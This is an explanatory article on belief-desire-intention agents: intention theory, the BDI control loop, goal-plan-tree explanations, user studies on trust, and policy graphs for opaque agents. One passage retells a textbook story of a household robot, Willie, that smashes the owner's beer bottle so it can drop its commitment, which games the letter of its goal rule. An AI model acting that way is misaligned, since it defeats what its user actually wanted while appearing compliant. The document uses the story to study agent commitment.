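# Explaining and aligning AI agents through their desires, deliberation and values

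## What does it mean to explain an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot or a program that plays a video game. People explain one another's actions by what they believed, wanted and decided to do, and since the 1980s philosophers, logicians and programmers have studied how far these terms apply to machines. The best-known result is the belief-desire-intention model, or BDI. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) identify three strands of BDI: a philosophical account of humans as planners, a family of logics, and a group of programming frameworks in which beliefs, desires and intentions are the agent's main data structures. Researchers have since applied the same terms to agents that were not designed with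 them, such as neural networks that learn by trial and error.

A household robot brushes half of a dirty kitchen floor and then rolls out of the door, and its owner wants to know why. An explanation by inputs would be that the pixels around a dark patch and the load on the brush motor contributed most to the output "turn towards the door". An explanation by purpose would be that the robot left to fetch a sponge because the brush was not removing a stain. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) call these explanations data-driven and goal-driven, and note that most research has gone into the data-driven kind. Gimenez-Abalos (2024) objects in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* that nobody can understand a course of action from a map of which inputs mattered. The listener has to guess the purpose, and may guess wrongly by assuming that the machine learns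 as people do.

Explanations by purpose can also be lengthened or shortened on request. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that moved up because it wanted a sponge. A listener who asks why it went up can be told that it believes the sponges are there, and that it believes this because it sees one in the upper part of its visual input. For a listener in a hurry, "it wanted to clean something" would be enough. The agent's inputs appear at the end of the full explanation, as grounds for a belief, and an engineer who suspects a smeared lens will want to start with them.

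### The terms

Writers use several of these words loosely. The table fixes one meaning for each.

| Term | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What an agent takes to be true of the world, of itself or of other agents | The sponge is in the hall cupboard |
| Epistemic state | Everything an agent knows, believes or is unsure of, including its beliefs about other agents' beliefs | All the robot's beliefs, its doubt whether the cupboard is open, its belief that the owner thinks the floor is clean |
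| Desire | An outcome or act that an agent is disposed to bring about | A clean kitchen; a clean bedroom; a full battery |
| Deliberation | The step in which an agent chooses which of its desires to pursue | Kitchen now, bedroom later |
| Intention | A desire the agent has committed itself to pursuing | A clean kitchen |
| Planning | Working out how to fulfil an intention | Go to the cupboard, take the sponge, return, scrub |
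| Policy | The rule, written or learnt, that gives the probability of each action in each state | At a stain without a sponge: leave with probability 0.9, keep brushing with probability 0.1 |
| Value | A standard, such as safety or fairness, for judging states of the world better or worse | Hygiene; quiet; the household's safety |
| Norm | A rule in a group or institution that obliges, forbids or permits conduct | No noise near the bedroom after ten at night |

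Beliefs can be false (someone may have moved the sponge), which is why *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) distinguishes them from knowledge. Desires can conflict with one another. Deliberation, which selects a goal, is easily confused with planning, which works out how to achieve it. If the robot says it was going "to fetch a sponge", its owner learns how it meant to get the kitchen clean, but not why it was working on the kitchen rather than the bedroom.

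### Why intention is more than belief plus desire

An older view in philosophy, the desire-belief model, does not treat intention as a separate mental state. On that view, intending to start the car is just having certain desires about starting it and certain beliefs about how to do so. The philosopher Michael Bratman rejected this view in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), arguing that people are planning creatures who decide things in advance and then organise their later conduct around those decisions.

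Bratman argues that intentions must be consistent in a way that desires need not be. He can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Intentions have to fit together into one overall plan that the agent could carry out if its beliefs are true. He also argues from ties. People often pick one of two options that attract them equally, and since their desires and beliefs do not favour either option, something else must settle the choice. Even a desire that outweighs all its rivals may lack commitment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), which summarises Bratman's later book. An intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and guides further reasoning about means. It can do this while the plan still has many gaps, and it lets people coordinate with their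 own later selves and with each other.

Bratman also argued that someone can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous person plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He tries for both anyway, to improve his odds of hitting one, and his skill lets him hit target 1 intentionally. But if he had intended to hit target 1, then by symmetry he would also have intended to hit target 2, and he knew he could not hit both. An agent's skilled pursuit of an outcome therefore does not prove to an observer that the agent is committed to it.

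Not everyone accepts the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Ridge and Neil Sinhababu among those who have returned to reducing intention to desire and belief about means, and Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny among those who doubt that intentions must meet any special demand for consistency beyond the ordinary reasons for action. Some experimental evidence supports Bratman. In the four experiments of *Intention beyond desire* (2023), people steered towards one of two equally desirable destinations on a screen, and they persisted with a goal in ways that a purely desire-driven agent did not. This is good evidence that people behave as if committed, but it does not quite settle the philosophical question, because a defender of the older view could explain the persistence by adding a desire not to change course.

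The engineering case for intentions holds whichever side is right. Rao and Georgeff start from an agent that computes about as fast as its world changes. If it reconsiders its choice at every step, it spends its time calculating, and the world may change again before it finishes. It carries out outdated plans if it never reconsiders. To balance the two at all, it must store the course of action it last chose, and this stored choice is its intention.

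The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized the idea in logic. Their 1990 paper, *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, focuses on when an agent may drop a goal. A 1994 web survey, *Cohen and Levesque*, gives their definition of a persistent goal. The agent wants *p* to come true at some point, believes that *p* is not true now, and will not give *p* up until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of first believing that it is about to do the action and then doing it. The belief condition excludes actions done by accident.

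The theory also has to allow an agent to expect a side effect of its action without intending it. For example, a patient can intend to go to the dentist, and believe that it will hurt, without intending to be in pain.

*Practical Reasoning Agents*, a set of lecture slides for a textbook on multi-agent systems, illustrates the problem of how committed an agent should be with a story about Willie, a household robot whose owner sends it for a beer. The first Willie agrees and then wanders off to do something else. The manufacturer fixes that, but the next Willie delivers the beer even though the owner has called "never mind". The third knows that it may drop a commitment once the goal is impossible, so it smashes the bottle to make the goal impossible. The third Willie doesn't violate the letter of the persistent-goal definition, which shows how little commitment guarantees on its own.

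### The BDI cycle

A BDI agent is one whose programmer gave it explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *Practical Reasoning Agents* builds up its control loop in stages, and the full version runs like this, with *B*, *D* and *I* for the three sets and π for the plan:

1. **Revise beliefs.** The robot takes in a new percept ρ and updates what it believes: *B* := brf(*B*, ρ), where brf is the belief revision function. The stain has survived ten passes, so the robot gives up the belief that brushing will remove it.
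2. **Generate options.** From its beliefs and its current intentions it derives the desires now open to it: *D* := options(*B*, *I*). It could finish the kitchen, start on the bedroom or recharge.
3. **Filter.** It commits to some of these and leaves the rest: *I* := filter(*B*, *D*, *I*). It settles on the kitchen. Steps 2 and 3 together make up deliberation.
4. **Choose a plan.** π := plan(*B*, *I*). In most BDI systems, as Agiollo and Omicini point out, the agent does not compose a plan from scratch. It picks one that a programmer wrote beforehand, so an agent without a plan for stains will never set out to remove one.
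5. **Act.** It performs the first action in the plan, senses again and revises its beliefs again.
6. **Reconsider.** If the plan has run out, or the robot believes that the intention is fulfilled or impossible, the loop starts over. Otherwise a separate function, reconsider(*I*, *B*), decides whether the moment calls for fresh deliberation. If the intention survives but the plan no longer works, because the cupboard turns out to be locked, the robot makes a new plan for the same end.

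Designs differ most in the sixth step. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared bold agents, which never stop to reconsider, with cautious ones, which reconsider after every action, and varied how fast the environment changed. Bold agents did better when it changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed when their intentions could no longer succeed and when unexpected opportunities arose.

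Real systems have to compromise between constantly reconsidering their intentions and never reconsidering them. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. Its sequencing agent kept to a landing order until it believed either that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its assigned time. Under classical decision theory, it would have recomputed the whole order whenever the wind shifted.

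This kind of commitment also affects explanation. Suppose a plant pot falls over in the hall and the robot rolls past the soil on its way to the cupboard. Given its present beliefs and desires, it may well have more reason to clean up the soil. It rolls past because it chose the kitchen two minutes ago and has not reconsidered, so an explanation that left out that choice would be wrong.

### How people explain what someone did on purpose

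The psychologist Bertram Malle sorted ordinary people's explanations of intentional acts into three kinds. People mostly give *reasons*, which are the beliefs and desires the agent acted on, as in "It wanted the sponge and thought the sponge was in the hall." A reason can also be a valuing, a statement that the agent preferred one available option to another.

People may also explain where the reasons came from by citing their *causal history*, such as a person's upbringing, character or culture, or a robot's training. For example, the robot's makers may have rewarded it for removing stains in a thousand simulated kitchens. That would explain why the robot wants to remove stains, even though it did not consider its training when it acted. People may also cite *enabling factors*, which explain how the act could succeed. Here, the door was open and the battery had enough charge.

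People explaining a machine that learns may give its causal history when the listener wanted a reason. Saying that a robot's training rewarded clean floors doesn't explain to its owner why it left the kitchen just then, because the same was true while it stayed. Gimenez-Abalos applies Malle's scheme to artificial agents and places under causal history the question of why an agent in a cooking game put delivering soup ahead of dropping an onion in the pot. That category seems to fit the question only loosely. If the agent compared the two and preferred the soup, that preference was one of its reasons in Malle's sense. The question does belong under causal history if training had fixed the order beforehand and the agent compared nothing.

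### Stored states and ascribed states

In the BDI cycle, beliefs and intentions are items in memory that a programmer can print out. Many agents store no such items. A game-playing network, for example, may consist only of a policy, with no part labelled "desire". Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call an agent *opaque* if its policy is private or too complex to understand. An observer has to infer such an agent's desires and intentions from its behaviour, for instance with a policy graph, a model the observer builds by counting states and actions. The two sorts of agent differ in how they work internally, not necessarily in how they are specified. Rao and Georgeff allow that engineers may specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions and then build it without matching data structures. They still recommend the data structures because these make a system easier to maintain and help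 it communicate with people.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what an observer claims by ascribing a desire to a machine that stores none. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purposes, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in rich detail, the thing has beliefs and desires, and no further fact is needed. He did not claim that each belief corresponds to a separate item inside the thing, or that the thing is conscious. In one of his examples, a chess program's play led a programmer to remark that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was apt and useful for prediction, though no line of the code contained such a rule.

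More cautiously, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues hold that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions, because they are not conscious, but that describing them in these terms still helps people understand and predict them. Other philosophers have criticised Dennett directly. Ned Block imagined a machine that finds every reply in an immense table. Its replies would match an intelligent speaker's word for word, yet it would have no intelligence, so Block concluded that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something has a mind.

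An owner can leave most of this dispute aside, since the definitions in the table require only dispositions and commitments. A more practical difficulty is that different desires can lead to the same actions at first. If the charging dock stands next to the hall cupboard, a robot that wants the sponge and a robot that wants to recharge will leave by the same door. Either desire would explain what the owner has seen so far, but the two lead to different predictions about what the robot will do next.

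### Explaining a choice and checking it

People want explanations of this sort either to understand an agent's choice or to find out whether its choices serve the values its designers or users intended. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a self-driving car that does not slow down enough in a busy area and so seems to put speed before safety. The explanation "It intended to arrive by nine" may satisfy a passenger who only wants to understand the ride, but it does not tell a safety inspector whether the car is acceptable.

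To do that, the inspector needs a standard outside the car that specifies which values count and how much lost time a given gain in safety is worth. Formal models of value are attempts to supply one. People will also disagree about the standard, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that two observers with different values may read the same trace of actions differently. The inspector also needs to know the car's beliefs to tell whether it needs a better sensor or different priorities, because a car that ranks safety first but has failed to detect the pedestrians will drive exactly like one that gives their safety no weight.

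Intentions also leave something out, because agents can foresee side effects without intending them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who pumps water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He neither wants nor intends to harm the people inside, but he still poisons them intentionally. An inspector who looked only at his intentions would miss the poisoning, so a check against values has to cover what the agent expected to happen as well as what it was trying to achieve.

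## How can an agent with explicit goals explain its actions, and does that help people?

A BDI agent keeps its goals, plans and beliefs in memory, so software can look up why the agent acted instead of guessing. The hard part is deciding what to report. Even a simple agent's action may involve dozens of subgoals and conditions, and a listener wants only the few that are relevant to the question. The computer scientist Michael Winikoff and several co-authors have developed rules for selecting these and tested the resulting explanations on people. The rules produce precise explanations, but the evidence that these help people is mixed.

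### The goal-plan tree

The rules operate on a *goal-plan tree*, which sets out every way the agent has of reaching a goal. The goal is at the top, subgoals branch off below it, and the tips of the branches are actions. The standard example comes from Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2022), in *Why Bad Coffee?*. A visitor to a university wants coffee. The coffee in the shared kitchen is free but bad, and the machine needs a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has a better machine in her office, and a shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. Written out for an agent, the tree looks like this:

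- **Get coffee** (do one of these)
  - **Get kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available (do these in order)
    - **Get a staff card** (do one of these): get own card, if the agent has one; get a colleague's card, if one is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - **Get office coffee**, if Ann is in her office (do these in order)
    - Go to the office, get a pod, get the coffee
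  - **Get shop coffee**, if the agent has money (do these in order)
    - Go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, distinguishes five types of goal in such a tree. An *all* goal requires the agent to do everything beneath it in any order, and a *seq* goal requires the same in a fixed order. A *one* goal lets the agent pick freely among the options whose conditions hold. A *sone* goal requires it to take the first option on a fixed list whose condition holds. An *xone* goal has mutually exclusive conditions, so only one option can be available at a time. This matters for explanation because an agent can show a preference only at a *one* goal. Both choices in the coffee tree, where to get coffee and whose card to use, are *one* goals.

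### Collecting the reasons

The algorithm answers "why did you do X?" using the tree and a trace, which is the list of actions the agent performed. If X is not in the trace, the answer is "I didn't". Otherwise, the algorithm collects three kinds of explanatory factor.

*Desires* come from the ancestors of X, the goals above it in the tree. The algorithm skips any goal that only offers a choice of options, because the chosen option is more informative. For example, "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee".

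*Beliefs* come from conditions that held or failed. For the agent to reach X, the preconditions of X and of the actions before it had to hold, as did the conditions on X and its ancestors. The algorithm omits preconditions that the agent brought about by an earlier step. For example, an agent that has just walked to the shop need not mention that it was at the shop. Where the agent faced a choice, the algorithm also reports the failed conditions that ruled options out. At a *sone* goal, it reports these only for options earlier in the list. At an *xone* goal, it reports none, since the chosen option's condition already implies that the others failed.

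*Valuings* come from the available options that the agent passed over. For example, if the agent went to the kitchen when it could have gone to the shop, it preferred the kitchen.

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" then contains six factors. The last column of the table shows what happens to each factor when the listener instead asks "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

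| Factor | Why it is in the full answer | With "instead of a colleague's?" |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | Ancestor of the action | Dropped: either card would serve |
| Belief: I have my own card | Condition on the action | Kept |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Condition on the kitchen option | Dropped: it supports either card |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | Failed condition that ruled out the office | Dropped: it concerns where to get coffee |
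| Valuing: my own card over a colleague's | Both were available | Kept |
| Valuing: the kitchen over the shop | Both were available | Dropped: it concerns where to get coffee |

If the software says only that the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop, people may still ask why. *Why Bad Coffee?* addresses this by having the designer label each option with its effects, such as coffee quality, price and distance, and rank these attributes. The software can then add that the chosen option "has the best quality of coffee (and that is the most important attribute)". If the agent takes the worse coffee even though quality ranks first, the software can explain that the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

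*Why Bad Coffee?* also adds two kinds of factor to the six above. A *link* explains an action by what it makes possible later. For example, the agent went to the kitchen because it has to be there to get coffee. A *failure* factor explains an action by an earlier attempt that failed. If the visitor sets out for Ann's office, finds that she has left for a meeting and goes to the shop, part of the reason is that he tried to get pod coffee and failed. The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

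### "Instead of what?"

People who ask why someone did something often have an alternative in mind. Philosophers and psychologists call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. Winikoff uses the foil to filter the answer, which still explains the fact but leaves out whatever does not help to explain why the agent did that instead of the foil.

The filter drops a desire if its goal is an ancestor of both fact and foil, and likewise drops conditions on shared ancestors. It also drops the preconditions of every action before the fact. Here Winikoff relies on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers follow rules of relevance. A listener who asks only about the third action presumably found the first two unsurprising. For failed conditions and valuings, the filter finds the lowest goal in the tree that fact and foil share, because the agent chose between them there. It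 keeps factors from that choice and from choices further down towards the fact, and drops those from higher up. In the coffee example, the lowest goal the two cards share is "get a staff card", so the filter drops everything about the office and the shop.

Often the listener leaves the foil unstated. The algorithm then finds every valid foil, computes the answer for each and combines them:

*E*(X/?) = ⋃ *E*(X/f), for all f in vf(X)

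Here *E*(X/f) is the set of factors that explain why the agent did X rather than f, and vf(X) is the set of valid foils. An action is a valid foil if the agent did not do it, it branches off from X at some choice, and each of the two actions could have been the first on its branch. A factor is left out of the explanation only if it is left out for every valid foil.

This is cautious, but it does not shorten the explanation in the coffee example. Going to the shop is a valid foil for getting one's own card, and the two actions diverge at the top of the tree, so the filter removes none of the six factors. The combined answer also contains all six. Even a listener who asks specifically about the shop is told that the agent prefers its own card to a colleague's, which has little to do with the shop.

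To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and at most five branches from any goal. He based these limits on a tree that other researchers had written for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, he simulated a run that included the action and compared the length of the full answer with that of the contrastive answer for each valid foil. Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stopped growing, so the difference in length increased as the full answer got longer. Contrastive answers were also much shorter for two trees that Winikoff took from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

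The result is encouraging for larger agents, whose full explanations would otherwise become unreadable. But the test covered only questions that name a foil, so there is no figure for questions that leave it unstated. The test also counted factors without checking whether the right ones remained, which only a test with people could establish.

### What people prefer to hear

*Why Bad Coffee?* reports an early survey of 109 people recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each read the coffee story, learned which coffee the agent had fetched and ranked five explanations. They ranked two explanations highest. One combined beliefs with a valuing, and the other gave only a specific valuing, that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Two of the three groups preferred the combination. A vague valuing, that this was the best possible coffee available,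 generally came last, except in the group whose agent had gone to the shop, where it was informative.

A second survey used a different story. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM that knows they usually walk home, cycle or take the bus. One day SAM buys a bus ticket unprompted, which surprises them, and they press a "please explain" button. The participants, mostly recruited through university lectures, student mailing lists and social media, rated and ranked five explanations built from four ingredients:

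- beliefs (no bicycle was available, but money was)
- a valuing (the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user)
- a desire (SAM wanted to let the user take the bus)
- a link (SAM had to buy a ticket before the user could take the bus).

People ranked the explanation with beliefs and the valuing first. The valuing alone and the version with all four ingredients came next, with no significant difference between them. The two versions without a valuing came last. In a statistical model of the rankings, including the valuing raised the odds that people preferred an explanation by 1,002%, or about elevenfold. Including beliefs raised the odds by 127% and including desires raised them by 72%, but these two effects did not differ significantly. Including the link lowered the odds by 69%.

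The elevenfold figure needs some caution because it comes from one story and one sentence about speed. That sentence also included SAM's guess about what the user cared about, and people may have liked having a guess they could correct more than the preference itself. The finding about links is weaker still, because only one explanation contained a link and it was also the longest. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore do not recommend leaving links out. They do advise against the older practice of giving a single belief or desire, since the favourite explanation was longer than two of its rivals. The general preference for valuings is still fairly credible, because they did well in both surveys, which used different stories and participants.

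### Whether the explanations help

People may like an explanation that doesn't help them, so Winikoff tested preference and effect separately in the 2026 study. He recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and randomly assigned them to receive a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. In every scenario the machine did something sensible, such as mixing the batter by hand because there was no mixer.

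Winikoff discarded 30 of the 161 responses because the participants failed at least one attention check, and another 27 because their answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent. That left 104, or about 35 per group. The table gives the median trust in each machine on a five-point scale. The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations between one passage and another, so the table shows both values. The order of the three groups is the same either way.

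| Median trust (1 to 5) | Contrastive explanation | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both the robot (*p* = 0.009) and the drone (*p* = 0.04). Neither kind differed significantly from giving no explanation. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

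Participants also said in each scenario whether they believed the machine had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were significantly less sure that it had than people who had read none (*p* = 0.010 and 0.012). People who had read contrastive explanations were more confident than those who had read full ones in two other scenarios, and felt they understood better in one. These advantages are less certain, because two of the three results had *p*-values of about 0.04, and with six scenarios to test, one such result could easily occur by chance. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ between the groups in any scenario.

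At the end, participants saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and chose between them. They preferred the contrastive version in the first two scenarios and the full version in the third and fourth, with no significant preference in the fifth and sixth. The third and fourth were also the two scenarios in which the longer, full explanation had lowered people's confidence in a machine that was behaving properly. Winikoff notes that Yotam Amitai and colleagues found a similar gap between the explanations people prefer and the explanations that work, in a study of agents that learn by trial and error.

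### Why explaining brought so little

Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complicated. In the first scenario, the robot takes ingredients from a cupboard. Its full explanation lists five factors, including that it has not collected the ingredients, that it has not collected everything it needs and that it wants to collect everything it needs. The contrastive version gives only one, that all the ingredients are at home. Five reasons for such a simple action could reasonably make a reader wonder whether the robot is working properly.

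People may also have had no use for the information. Frank Kaptein and colleagues, whose study Winikoff cites, found that explanations made participants less likely to follow a system's recommendations, and speculated that the explanations told them things they already knew. The same could apply here, because participants first read a description of the situation that typically contained the main reason for the action. For example, they read that there was no mixer, then that the robot mixed by hand, then that it did so because there was no mixer. People normally ask for explanations when something surprises them, as SAM's bus ticket did. That may be part of why SAM's explanations gave people useful information, but the SAM survey cannot confirm this because it had no group without an explanation.

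Badly chosen foils probably explain some of the preferences. In the third scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer is that it has a spatula. That helps someone who expected it to toss the pancake in the air. Someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know that the first side was ready, but the filter removed that reason. Winikoff gives this explanation for the third scenario, and it also seems to fit the fourth, in which a drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station. The contrastive answer is that the drone was not yet at the station, which explains why it did not charge on the spot. Most people would sooner ask why it was going to charge at all, and only the full explanation mentions the low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

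Explanations should produce *appropriate* trust, high when the machine deserves it and low when it does not. But the machines in all six scenarios acted sensibly, so the study could only count higher trust as a success and could not test whether a good explanation would expose a mistake. It also asked people how well they thought they understood the machine, without testing whether they could predict what it would do next. A study of self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues suggests that the choice of measure matters. As Winikoff reports it, contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding, but they did make people better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss, which could be more useful to an inspector than a rise in trust.

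Trust also depends on the person. People's general trust in technology correlated moderately with their trust in SAM (0.46, among 74 people) and in the pancake robot (0.52), and somewhat less with their trust in the drone (0.38). In these studies, explanations changed trust only slightly.

### Explaining what happened in a particular run

The tree describes what an agent can do in general, so it can't represent that the agent did the same thing three times for different reasons, or that a plan called itself repeatedly. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, instead bases the explanation on a record of the run. As the agent works, it reports its goals, actions and current beliefs to a separate program, the explainer, which stores them with time stamps, along with the plans the agent chose. Each factor in an answer therefore has a time. For instance, a desire has the form "the agent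 adopted goal *G* at time *t*", and a valuing records that two plans were applicable at *t* and the agent preferred one of them.

Their example is a cleaning robot that checks locations one by one and carries any garbage to a bin. When asked why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the explainer returned a list that included eight factors. One was that there was garbage at the robot's location at time 2, and another was that there had been none at time 1, so it had kept checking. Five were desires, such as taking the garbage and carrying it to the bin. The eighth was that a rival plan, for locations without garbage, did not apply at time 2, which restates the first factor in negative form. The list is accurate, and a programmer could use it to reconstruct the decision, but as an answer for the robot's owner it has the same fault as the full explanations in the 2026 study.

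AgentSpeaX has a version for Jason, a widely used language for programming BDI agents. Jason normally takes the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them, so the explainer can report which earlier plans did not apply but has no preference to report. It produces valuings, the most popular ingredient of explanations, only if the programmer supplies extra information about preferences. The project is still a prototype. For the example, Winikoff and colleagues translated the robot's record by hand into the form the explainer needs, and they did not test the explanations on people. They also define messages that one agent can use to ask another for its reasons.

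### Different answers for different listeners

A programmer debugging an agent needs details that would confuse the agent's owner. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, therefore propose explaining the same event at three levels. In their example, a household robot that fetches beer, but must keep to a daily limit set by the health authorities, one day refuses to fetch one.

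At the *domain* level, for the owner, the explanation is that the robot checked the request against the daily limit and could not satisfy it. At the *design* level, for software architects, the explanation in BDI terms is that the robot's goal of getting the owner a beer failed, and it formed an intention to deal with the failure using a plan called "too_much_beer". At the *implementation* level, a developer can follow the numbered reasoning cycle and see which plans the robot considered, the intention it created and the message it sent.

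The software builds these levels from the bottom up, first turning the system's log into a list of events and then mapping patterns of low-level events onto single events at the level above. At each level, a separate rule determines which events explain which. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) describe the rules they chose in a summary under the same title. At the implementation level, an event's explanation is the nearest goal belonging to the same intention. At the design level, an event's explanation is the nearest event that caused it, so an intention explains an action, and a goal explains the intention. The levels must also agree, so if one design-level event explains another, the same must hold for the low-level events beneath them.

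So far the prototype covers only the implementation and design levels. The domain level, which ordinary users need, would take the most extra work because it requires knowledge that is not in the log, such as which events matter to the owner and what to call them. Someone would have to write this down for each application.

In Louise Dennis and Nir Oren's method, the listener directs the explanation by asking questions. Winikoff and colleagues discuss this method as an alternative to their own. Two parties with different views of what happened reveal those views to each other step by step. One asks why the agent did or did not do something. A question about an action is answered with the plan that led to it, a question about a plan with the beliefs that triggered it, and a question about a belief with what the agent sensed or an earlier plan that produced it. The exchange continues until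 the parties find where their views differ.

Suppose a planetary rover stops at a waypoint when its operator expected it to drive on and drill for a sample. The operator asks why it did not move. The two agree that the rover was at the waypoint and still had the goal of reaching the drilling site. They disagree about whether the terrain was safe, and the rover replies that it had sensed unsafe ground from a certain moment on. The operator learns the one thing he did not know without having to read the rest of the rover's reasoning.

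Explaining an action through dialogue addresses the two most likely faults of the full explanations, their length and their repetition of what people already knew. Dennis and Oren prove that such a dialogue always ends. They also prove that if the two parties disagree about an action, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to a plan that one of them lacks, a different order of priority among plans or a different observation. The proof assumes that both sides apply the program's rules without error and forget nothing, which would be hard for a human operator. In their demonstrations, software played both parts, and many of the dialogues it generated included questions that a person would find pointless. Asking only about points of disagreement keeps the dialogues shorter. Whether real users would find the cause of a disagreement remains untested.

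### Only as good as the tree

All these methods draw on what a designer wrote: the tree or plan library, the conditions, the names of the goals and any ranking of the options. A record of the run can show which plan the agent followed and when, but not that the plan had the wrong name or that its condition did not do what the designer intended.

In the fifth and sixth scenarios of Winikoff's study, readers received a false account of what the drone was trying to do. The drone has a request to deliver supplies, yet both full explanations mention a task to *guide* the rescuer. Software generated the content from a goal-plan tree and Winikoff put it into English by hand, so the error could have come from either step.

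The agent also cannot explain why it passed over an option that the designer never thought of. A visitor might ask the coffee agent why it did not ask Ann to bring a cup back with her. The tree contains no such action, so it is not a valid foil and the agent cannot answer. The tree also omits the designer's reasons, so if it ranks quality above price, the agent can report the ranking but cannot defend it.

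The beer robot's explanation sounds sensible, which makes a small error in its code easy to miss. Its limit is ten beers a day, but the code that Yan and colleagues print makes it refuse only when the owner has already drunk more than ten. The robot therefore serves an eleventh beer, refuses the twelfth, and tells its owner that it may not give him more than ten.

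## How can desires be ascribed to an agent whose workings cannot be read?

A neural network that learnt to play a game by trial and error has no goal-plan tree to inspect, but an observer can watch it play, guess what it wants and count how often it achieves it. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) formalise this procedure in *Policy Graphs and Intention*. They treat the observer's guess as a desire and use recorded runs to estimate the probability that the agent will fulfil it from its present state. The method requires no access to the agent's code, training or rewards, but someone must choose the terms that describe the agent's world and propose desires to test, and the results depend heavily on both choices.

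### Building a policy graph

Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah used this approach in 2017 to explain how robot controllers behave, and later work kept the basic recipe:

1. **Record.** The observer logs the agent's states and actions over many runs.
2. **Describe.** A set of rules called a *discretiser* turns each raw state into a few predicates, which are short statements about it. A household robot's camera image and motor readings might become "in the hall, battery low, carrying nothing". Moments with the same predicates count as the same state.
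3. **Count.** For each state s, the observer works out P(s), the share of all observations in that state; P(a|s), how often the agent took action a there; and P(s'|a,s), how often state s' followed. If the robot stood at its dock 200 times and docked on 160 of them, the probability of docking there is 0.8.

The graph's nodes are states, and its arrows are the observed moves between them. P(a|s) describes the agent's policy, and P(s'|a,s) describes how the world changes after an action. Each probability is a ratio of counts, so a sceptical listener can check it against the observed events.

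The observer calculates the probability of a whole course of action by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. This relies on the *Markov property*, the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state, not on how the agent got there. The assumption fails if the predicates omit something the agent remembers. For example, a robot in the hall may sometimes be on its way to the cupboard and sometimes on its way back. If the predicates record only that the robot is in the hall, the graph will give both cases the same averaged probabilities.

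Choosing predicates therefore involves a compromise. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, a longer preprint on the same method, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) advise keeping the number of states small enough that new observations usually match old ones. The predicates must also make sense to the listener and be able to express the desires being tested. An expert is more likely to choose well the first time, but anyone can try a set, look at the results and revise it, as long as the raw recordings still exist.

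Choosing the graph that makes the agent look most predictable can go wrong, as the preprint shows with a toy example. An agent at a traffic light earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. It goes up on green, goes left on yellow, and picks at random among left, right and down on red. Because green is rare, a graph that separates red from the other two colours leaves less uncertainty about the agent's actions than one that separates green from the other two. But the graph that separates red groups green with yellow, so it loses the distinction the agent needs to earn its reward.

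### From a desire to an intention

Early policy graphs explained an action by the state in which the agent took it. For example, a robot moved north because it was south of the delivery area and had the part. This gives the circumstances of the action but not its purpose, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues added desires.

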